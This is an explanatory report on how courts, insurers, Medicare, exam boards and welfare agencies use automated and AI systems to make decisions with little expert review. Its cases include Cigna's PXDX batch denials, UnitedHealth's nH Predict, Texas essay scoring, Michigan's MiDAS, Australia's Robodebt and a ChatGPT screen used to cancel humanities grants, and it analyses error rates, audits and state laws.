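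Roth's argument is persuasive, because without a rule a party may face a weaker reliability test if it doesn't call an expert. But the rule will not be adopted soon, if it ever is. The committee that oversees all the federal court rules also left it for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The revised draft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for at least three years.

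The evidence committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. By early November, Law360 reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

### What medicine lacks

Document review works as well as it does largely because the other side wants to find what the software missed. The plaintiffs in the chicken case had money at stake and lawyers who could read the sample results, and a special master could order more searching. A patient whose summary has passed an AI judge usually doesn't know the judge exists, and doesn't have a lawyer until after the harm has happened.

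The LinkedIn case shows that an opponent needs information to be an effective check. A hospital could give its audit results to an outside party with a reason to look for mistakes, such as a patient-safety group or its liability insurer. That party should also see some of the summaries that the hospital's specialists considered safe, because it can't tell whether the specialists were too lenient if it sees only the failures they admitted.

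Lawyers on both sides also share a measure, recall. They may argue about whether 75% is enough, but they agree that someone should estimate how many relevant documents the search missed. No rule requires a hospital to do the same for an AI judge that grades summaries. A hospital could easily copy the chicken protocol by mixing passed and flagged summaries and having specialists label them all without seeing the judge's verdicts.

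A hospital checking discharge summaries with an AI judge shouldn't copy the 70% to 80% recall standard from legal document review. If 400 of its 20,000 summaries are unsafe, a judge with that recall would miss 80 to 120. A company that misses an email may have produced another copy of it, but a patient usually has only one discharge summary.

In medicine, named people sign for individual patients, but nobody has to sign a statement that the hospital made a reasonable inquiry into how often its AI judge misses an unsafe summary. The hospital could ask its chief medical officer to sign such a statement each year, including the size of the audit sample and the estimated miss rate.

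## Health insurance denials without a doctor's review

Patients can appeal when a health insurer refuses to pay, but few do. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to the US government's own coverage for older and disabled people, denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. About 12% of those denials led to an appeal, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

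An adverse determination is an insurer's decision to deny, reduce or delay care as not medically necessary. Insurers make many of these decisions through prior authorization, which requires doctors to get permission before treating patients. Critics have accused two large insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, of letting software make adverse determinations that doctors barely reviewed. Both companies deny it, and neither case has gone to trial. A federal test of AI in Medicare has drawn similar complaints, but in that case government records confirm some of the problems.

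### Cigna's batches of denials

In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica described a Cigna system called PXDX, which checks whether the test or procedure on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor can deny the claim without opening the patient's file, and can sign many denials at once. According to internal documents, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

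At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes per file, they would take 10,000 hours, or about six working years. A doctor who signs a batch of 50 in one minute also averages 1.2 seconds per claim, and may not have looked at any of them.

Patients sued, and Potter reported in September 2026 that Cigna was still fighting the case. Cigna's own documents show how fast the claims were denied, but no court has found the denials unlawful, and nobody has published how many were wrong.

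Cigna has said that PXDX speeds up payment and doesn't stop anyone from getting care, because it applies only after treatment. According to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, a spokesperson said the company's denial process "is not powered by AI", and chief executive David Cordani told Congress in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial."

A program that matches codes against a list may well not be AI, but the patients' main complaint is that no doctor read their files. Denials based on the list could still be right most of the time, because some tests make no sense for some diagnoses and reading the file would rarely change the decision. But a patient may have had an unusual reason for the test, which a doctor can't learn from a single code without opening the file.

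### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with about six million earlier ones, according to Potter. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built it, and Humana, a rival insurer that also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth case is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His family and other families allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to cut off coverage.

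In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group's lawyers reply that only physicians deny coverage, and that these physicians don't rely on nH Predict to do so. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. When a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's information and decides.

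Both sides could be partly right, because a prediction can lead to a denial without being the reason for it. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. Suppose the program predicts 17 days for a patient who needs 30. A coordinator who schedules a review for day 17 gives the insurer an early chance to stop paying. The physician may then read the whole file and decide honestly, but some of those decisions will be wrong, and the patient might not have faced a decision that day if the prediction had been longer. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule, and that the predictions also help them arrange care at home in time.

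Targets for staff could have a stronger effect. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of their predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if the goal applied to the average stay rather than to each patient's stay, coordinators would have had good reason to avoid stays longer than predicted.

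A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) cites the investigation's figures for one plan, 10.9% in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with the families' account but doesn't prove it, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as nH Predict. The figures also concern prior authorization, whereas Lokken's family objects to the early end of a stay the insurer had already approved.

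### Why 90% is not an error rate

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. As Potter explains, this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Let $a$ be the share of denials that patients appeal and $v$ the share of appeals they win. If the appeals themselves reach the right result, the true error rate $e$ can be anywhere in this range:

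$$av \le e \le av + (1 - a)$$

By the lawsuit's figures, the share of denials that would be overturned if every one were appealed could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Across all Medicare Advantage plans, patients appeal about 12% of prior authorization denials and win more than 80% of those appeals, which still leaves a range of roughly 10% to 98%.

Appealed cases aren't a random sample. Patients probably appeal more often when their case is strong, which would make the error rate among the others lower than 90%. But an appeal takes energy or a relative who can handle the paperwork, so some of the sickest patients with the strongest cases may never file one. A reversal may also reflect medical records that the first reviewer didn't have.

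UnitedHealth could estimate how often independent doctors would disagree with its denials by having them decide a random sample of 300 cases again, without knowing the company's decision. If they disagreed with half of the sample, the true rate across all denials would probably be between 44% and 56%. A company that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to run this test, especially if it believes its other denials are sound, because the results could support that belief.

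### What the Lokken court will decide

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is whether it kept that promise.

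The court will therefore not decide whether Lokken needed more than 19 days of care. Whichever side wins, the verdict won't establish how often nH Predict is wrong or whether UnitedHealth's denials were right. The two sides may also argue about how much a physician must do before a decision counts as the physician's own.

The families have won access to a large amount of evidence. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluated and paid coordinators, and its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the program. Some of the documents date back to 2017. Elkins later gave the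 company until April 29 to produce them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the program's source code or the data, rules and medical guidelines behind it. The families may learn what the company wanted the program to do, but they probably won't be able to run it on old cases and measure its mistakes.

The families want back the part of their premiums that they say they overpaid, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). On September 1, Elkins let UnitedHealth add the filed-rate doctrine as a defense against this claim. Under that doctrine, courts generally refuse to second-guess prices that a regulator has approved. If the defense succeeds, the families may have to measure their losses another way.

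In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may change because Elkins also asked the two sides in September to propose new deadlines.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) program. The program covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to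 KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

A doctor sends the patient's records to a private technology company, whose AI can approve the request immediately. CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial. If the company approves, Medicare will generally pay. If the company refuses and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and the patient or doctor can appeal. A doctor can also skip the request, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of the Senate record.

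The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay. Hanson (2026) notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Poor scores for speed and accuracy also reduce its pay, but only by 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the program.

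These penalties look weak. If patients appealed and won at the same rates as in Medicare Advantage, a company would keep its payment for about nine denials in ten, whether or not those denials were correct. And if a doctor cancels the procedure after a refusal, there is no denied claim to appeal.

CMS's letters to the companies show that the first months went badly. On February 6, the agency told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though the limit was three days. It told Virtix Health, in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. EFF found that two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. At 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures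 that used to be completed in about two weeks.

Doctors also described denials that contradicted the patient's record. A radiologist in Oklahoma told KFF Health News about a request that stated four times that the patient had no numbness. The denial cited numbness as the reason. Some doctors suspect that AI invented such details. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, said he hadn't heard of any AI hallucinations. If a clinician reviewed this denial, as the rules require, the clinician either made the mistake or failed to catch it.

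Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, blamed a rushed start and said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. CMS administrator Mehmet Oz said the purpose was to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors, not to deny care. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the reported delays "unacceptable" in testimony to Congress, according to the Miami Herald.

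One set of figures suggests that human review matters. AASM, the professional society for sleep medicine, cites a Washington Post analysis of requests in Texas in which the approval rate rose from 62% to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first, or 58%, so they were clearly doing more than signing. They may not have been correcting errors, though, because the software may have sent those requests to a person without recommending a denial.

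WISeR has reduced the number of targeted procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the program's six states with others over its first six months. Steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the program. The study doesn't show whether the procedures that were not performed were the unnecessary ones, since refusing or delaying requests at random would also reduce the total.

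WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a bill to cut off the program's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11.

### What the state laws require

California passed the first prominent law on AI in coverage decisions, SB 1120, in 2024. Illinois acted the same year, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025. Most of these laws let software approve care by itself but require a qualified clinician to make medical denials. This makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

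The wording differs in ways that matter if an insurer signs denials as Cigna reportedly did:

| State | Main rule for medical denials | Does signing in batches, with files unopened, break it? |
|---|---|---|
| California | A qualified clinician decides after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Yes |
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director reviews each denial individually, uses independent medical judgment and doesn't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Yes |
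| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may deny, and an automated process may not decide alone | Unclear, because a clinician signed |
| Nebraska | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial | Unclear, because a clinician signed and PXDX may not be AI |

Washington also reserves these denials for a qualified clinician. It requires insurers to apply AI tools "fairly and equitably", according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). That rule is useful against discrimination, but an insurer could meet it while spending only one second on each claim.

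Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a person to sign off on the AI's decision but doesn't specify what that means. He added that, over time, people tend to approve whatever the computer suggests. The experiments on automation bias showed the same tendency.

The objection applies best to Illinois and Nebraska. Their laws forbid only decisions made by software alone, so an insurer can argue that any signature satisfies them, even one that took a second. California and Arizona describe what the clinician has to do, but neither sets a minimum amount of review. A doctor who opens each file for ten seconds could claim to have considered the patient's history, and a regulator would have trouble disproving this from the signature.

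An insurer could also avoid these laws by how it classifies a denial. KFF points out that almost all of the laws cover decisions about medical necessity, but not necessarily administrative ones, such as whether the plan excludes a service. If an insurer recorded a mismatch between diagnosis and test as a billing problem, it could argue that it never made a medical decision. Cigna's argument that PXDX isn't AI would be less useful in California, where the restrictions also cover algorithms and other software, or in Arizona, where the source of the recommendation doesn't matter.

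A state could make its law much easier to enforce by requiring insurers to record when a doctor opened each file, how long it stayed open and how many denials the doctor signed at once. These records would reveal batch signing, but detecting careless reading would require independent doctors to review a random sample of denials. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated systems at any time, so the commissioner could ask for such a sample. California requires insurers to assess their tools periodically for accuracy. These assessments would be more useful if insurers had to publish the share of denied claims that an independent doctor would have approved.

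Insurers object to the patchwork of state and federal rules. Dan Jones, of a trade group for nonprofit health plans, told KFF Health News that dealing with it takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP, the main insurers' group, wants a single national policy. In 2025, many insurers promised that medical professionals would review clinical denials of prior authorization, but a promise to "review" denials is as vague as the weaker state laws.

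### MACPAC's recommendations for Medicaid

MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, made four recommendations in June 2026. The first concerns the private managed care plans that cover many Medicaid patients. Federal rules already require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make these plans' denials, and MACPAC wants CMS to clarify that this person must review every denial an automated system proposes. Each denial would have to be based on the patient's own medical needs. The second recommendation would extend the requirement for a qualified person to the part of Medicaid that pays doctors directly.

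The other two deal with oversight. MACPAC wants CMS to explain how states can use existing reviews to monitor automation. It also wants states to require plans to disclose how they use these tools, including how they test and evaluate them. States and plans told MACPAC that their tools don't deny requests, but the commission found that governments can see little of how plans use the tools.

The recommendations are sensible but leave out an important check. Every state already hires outside organizations to review the quality of its Medicaid plans, but MACPAC notes that federal guidance doesn't require those reviewers to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate. CMS could require them to re-decide a few hundred randomly chosen denials from each plan every year. Whether or not a plan uses AI, this would measure what patients care about, which is whether its denials were appropriate.

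### Plans that the state laws don't reach

Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law on employee benefits, exempts these self-insured plans from most state insurance laws. According to KFF, most workers with employer insurance are in such plans, and ERISA would probably override state laws on how these plans use AI to handle claims.

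| Type of coverage | Who sets the rules for denials | Do the state AI laws apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that an insurer sells to individuals or employers | Mostly the state | Yes |
| Self-insured employer plan | US Labor Department | Generally no |
| Medicare Advantage | CMS | Generally no |
| Traditional Medicare, including WISeR | CMS | No |
| Medicaid managed care | CMS and the state | Depends on the state |

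The laws therefore don't generally cover nH Predict's use in Medicare Advantage and can't control WISeR. They also wouldn't cover many of the people whose claims Cigna processes, because Cigna runs self-insured plans for employers. Two people with the same insurer's name on their cards can have different rights, and a worker may not know which kind of plan the employer has.

ERISA requires a "full and fair review" of claims, but the Labor Department hasn't explained what that means when software is involved. In one recent case, the department accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without evaluating whether each patient's care was necessary. The administrator settled and set up a fund to compensate patients. The accusations resemble those against Cigna, so the existing standard may be enough to stop the worst practices if the department enforces it. Individual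 patients have less power because, if they win an ERISA claim, they can usually recover the denied benefit but not damages for the harm the denial caused.

Medicare Advantage has somewhat clearer rules. Since Lokken's denial, CMS has barred plans from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances, and it requires a health professional to review medical denials. But the rules don't specify how thorough that review must be.

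The federal government may also weaken existing state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' federal funding. The administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general consumer protection laws. It isn't clear whether the insurance laws would be overridden or kept. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that a challenge to the order would very likely succeed, because the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress. Congress has twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined.

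States could reduce the risk that a federal ban on state AI laws would block their rules by regulating the doctor instead of the software. Arizona requires independent medical judgment whether the recommendation came from an AI system, a list of codes or a colleague. A federal ban would be less likely to cover that requirement than Nebraska's rule, which applies only when AI is used.

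## Exam marking and benefit decisions without expert review

Governments also let software decide cases that experts used to judge, and later audits and lawsuits often show in detail what went wrong. State exam marking is the closest match to the hospital's AI judge. People mark a few thousand answers, and software trained to imitate their marking then marks millions of answers that no person reads.

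### Texas's exam essays

Texas pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade into high school. The results largely determine the A-to-F grade the state gives each school, and repeated failing grades can lead to a state takeover of the district. A 2023 redesign increased the number of written answers six- or sevenfold. The Texas Education Agency estimated that marking them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, so in December 2023 it switched most of the marking to an automated scoring engine. The engine uses features such as grammar, sentence variety and meaning to predict the score a person would give, and is not a chatbot.

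To train the engine, the agency gathered 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024) specifies roughly 3,000 answers for each question. The Tribune also reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and needed fewer than 2,000 a year later. The agency gave The Austin Chronicle much larger numbers for *Making the Grade*, a cut of almost 10,000 from about 15,000. Both sets of figures show a reduction of about two-thirds.

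The 3,000 answers are only the engine's initial training material. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, the contractor retrained the engine after that spring's test. It used between 2,515 and 23,129 new human-scored answers per question, holding some back to test the retrained engine. Two human markers had agreed on most of these answers, so they were probably easier to mark than average.

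Human markers scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers that spring. The engine's contractor chose about a tenth of all answers at random for them to score, and added those with unusual features or a low confidence score. The markers didn't see the engine's scores, and their scores replaced the engine's. This is a better design than most hospitals have, because it combines a random audit sample with a targeted one and the markers score independently of the engine.

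In the random sample, the engine matched the human score on 87.1% of short answers, and two people matched each other on 84.8%. The engine and people agreed less often on essays, which they scored from 0 to 6 for ideas and from 0 to 4 for language. Depending on the grade and the part, their scores were identical for 49% to 61% of essays and differed by at least two points for 7% to 13%. But the average scores were close, so the engine was not consistently harsher than people.

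The engine automatically gave some essays a zero with no human check, for reasons such as being blank, having fewer than nine words, being mostly in Spanish or consisting mainly of copied text. These made up about a tenth of the 3.2 million essays, and nearly 16% of those in third grade. The agency had said in an earlier public description, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), that answers coded for such reasons would go to human scorers.

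Most of these essays presumably deserved a zero, and a computer can do the counting. But it takes more judgment to decide whether a child who quotes heavily from the passage has written anything worth a point. The state could check the automatic zeros cheaply by having people score a few hundred of them.

### What districts found on re-marking

A district or parent can ask for a person to re-mark a test, and the state charges $50 if the score doesn't rise. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives the results:

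| Submitted by | Tests re-marked | Share that went up |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 answers | About 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | About 37% |
| All districts, 2024–25, by late July | About 21,600 | 28% |

At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing English to passing. Some could drop a remedial class, and one could stay in a period with the basketball team. The unsuccessful requests would have cost Dallas about $176,000, and the principal thought few parents at the school would risk even $50.

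Score increases on 28% or 35% of hand-picked tests are unsurprising and don't show that the engine was wrong a third of the time. Districts choose tests that seem to have been scored too low, much as patients choose which insurance denials to appeal, and the state never lowers a score on review. Ordinary disagreement between markers would also produce many increases. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human markers gave different scores for ideas on 41% to 51% of essays. If the human score was higher in half of those cases, a fifth to a quarter of randomly chosen essays would gain points for ideas alone.

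The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. In the 2024 sample, the engine and human scorers differed by two or more points on only about 7% of third-grade essays for either part.

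Something may have gone wrong with that year's third-grade question, perhaps involving the automatic zeros, but no published figures connect the two. The state's own random sample for that question would be better evidence than thousands more appeals, provided someone also re-marked a sample of the zeros.

Five Texas school districts had already sued in August 2024 to stop the state from publishing school grades, and 28 more joined them. They won an injunction, but the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed it and dismissed their claims on July 3, 2025, in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that judging an automated marking system takes expert testimony. The state had supplied 160 pages of it, and the districts had supplied none. He added that re-marking can show whether the system and a person agree, "but not necessarily which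 one was 'right.'"

That is true when two reasonable markers differ by a point on a single essay, but it is less convincing when a zero becomes a six. The districts had also asked for spreadsheets of essay scores and re-marking requests, which an expert witness would have needed, but the court considered the request too broad. As in the LinkedIn case, the side that doubted the machine had to show a fault without the data needed to find it.

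A Texas law from September 2025 replaces STAAR in the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Overview of House Bill 8* (2025). The law also requires automatic re-marking of certain tests by people from then on. The agency began this re-marking early, in December 2025, with essays by students one point short of the next performance level, as it announced in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

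This is fairer to families who wouldn't pay $50, and it directs markers to the students for whom one point matters most. But it would miss a third grader whose essay lost four points, unless that student was one point below a boundary.

Corrections can also reach schools too late. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that Arlington asked for re-marking in June 2025, but a problem at the state agency kept the new scores out of that year's school grades. In December, 38 Arlington schools received higher scores, and at least one school's grade rose from an F to a D.

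### The Massachusetts scoring error

Massachusetts uses similar software to score the essays in its state exams, the MCAS. People used to mark all of them. In grades 3 to 8, the software now gives the first score and a person re-scores 10% of the essays, while in grade 10 a person and the software each score every essay, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education.

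In 2025 the software wrongly scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, reports that a Lowell elementary school teacher noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. One score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third went from zero to six out of seven. The state's contractor, Cognia, then looked for other affected essays and rescored them by early August.

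The 1,400 essays across 145 districts average nearly ten per district. The state said the error affected one or two students per district on average, which can be right only if most of the corrections left students' overall results unchanged.

The department attributed the error to a "temporary technical issue" and did not explain why the 10% check had missed it. Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10% may be too few, but the weakness seems to lie elsewhere. If people re-scored a random tenth of the essays, they should have read about 140 of the 1,400, and almost certainly at least one.

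However, those 140 would have been spread among 75,000 essays in the check. Even if the two scores differed on every one of them, the overall agreement rate would have fallen by only 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A rule that someone must investigate every gap of four or more points would probably have caught the fault without any extra marking. (The check could also have failed because the fault began after the human readings, or because it affected only essays that people weren't going to read.)

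The teacher succeeded because they could compare the essay with its score and knew what the pupil could do. The state had also released preliminary results and given schools time to report problems. If Lowell had received only a total for each pupil, teachers might have assumed that a pupil with a zero on one essay had just had a bad day.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The next two systems applied fixed rules to income records and used neither AI judges nor expert labels. They belong here because each removed a caseworker's judgment from decisions about people's money, and because investigators later measured or documented the damage.

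The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether unemployment claimants had committed fraud. When its records conflicted, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Someone who didn't answer in time, perhaps because they had stopped using the account, could receive a fraud finding without a caseworker looking at the file. The state could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

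MiDAS ran without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015, according to Government Technology, and it reopened cases from as far back as 2007. Bridge Michigan reports that the state had designed the system to operate without human oversight.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state later re-examined 22,427 of the cases the computer had decided alone and found that 93% were wrong. The result became public in December 2016, more than three years after the automatic decisions began. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman who had requested the inquiry, then called for a review of all 53,633 cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

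A second review covered about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had checked 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The error rate was much lower than in the first review, although the two groups may have differed in ways other than staff involvement.

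The main reason was a rule used in both the staff's and the computer's decisions. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Suppose a worker earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, the $6,000 becomes about $462 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden earnings in each of the seven weeks without work.

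Without the reversals that involved averaging, the rate would have been about 13%. An employee who checked the calculation against the agency's rule would have found it correct, and could have caught the error only by questioning the rule or asking the employer for weekly figures. The US Labor Department eventually disallowed the practice.

A reversal didn't always prove that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers didn't. The 93% and 47.5% are therefore the shares of findings that the state couldn't support, which is the right measure for accusations of fraud.

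Since August 2015, trained staff have had to make every fraud determination. The state reassigned the agency's director to special projects in January 2017. It began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. In the fall of 2022, nine years after the first automatic findings, the state paid $20 million to settle a class action.

### Australia's Robodebt

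Australia made the same mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare department had long compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with their tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer investigated and could get payslips from the employer. Staff had time for about 20,000 of these cases a year.

Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the department's computers at one point sent about 20,000 letters a week. People had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. A student who worked only over the summer could end up with a debt for the months without work.

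The department had early warnings. Lawyers in its sister department doubted in 2014 that averaging was legal, and by January 2017 newspapers were carrying many reports of false debts. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, so the question never reached a court that could have bound the department. Other people kept getting letters until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court and stopped relying on averaging alone.

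Robodebt has no error rate comparable to Michigan's because nobody worked out how many people owed something. Every debt that rested only on averaging was legally invalid, but some of those people may still have owed money. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the rest, and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

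A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and named the ministers and officials it held responsible. In 2024, the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct. Those who had already left couldn't be fined or demoted, and taxpayers bore nearly all of the cost.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

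In April 2025, the US government canceled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), together worth over $100 million, partly because of verdicts ChatGPT had given on one-paragraph descriptions. The main record of this case is a federal judge's ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026).

Experts had carefully judged each grant application before the NEH funded it. Panels of scholars reviewed the applications, NEH staff made recommendations, a national council advised the agency's chair, and the chair decided. Chairs followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time.

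In early 2025, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated existing grants by how strongly they involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting office, then took over the review. Neither had worked with grants or reviewed research in the humanities.

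One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a project to recover ancient Jewish texts with special imaging, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. The words "at all" encouraged these answers, since a model can find some connection between diversity and almost any work on history or culture.

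People normally use an AI judge to extend experts' labels to new cases, but Fox used ChatGPT to overrule labels that NEH staff had already given. The staff's labels could have served as a calibration set. Comparing them with ChatGPT's labels on 50 grants would have revealed the disagreement, and somebody could then have read the applications to see which labels were right.

It isn't clear how much ChatGPT's verdicts changed the outcome. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, asked DOGE to spare projects whose written rationale showed no link to DEI, but it refused. ChatGPT may have supplied a reason for many cancellations that DOGE would have made anyway.

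McDonald didn't know that the rationales came from ChatGPT. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that some made no sense. DOGE staff wrote and sent the letters that ended the grants, and typed his signature on them. He had already told DOGE in an email that "it's your decision", giving up the chance to refuse that even a doctor who signs an AI's verdict too quickly still has.

Grantees learned within days that their money was gone, but not how the government had chosen them. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, with no mention of ChatGPT. After the judge ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more. The spreadsheets and prompt came out only because the grantees had sued.

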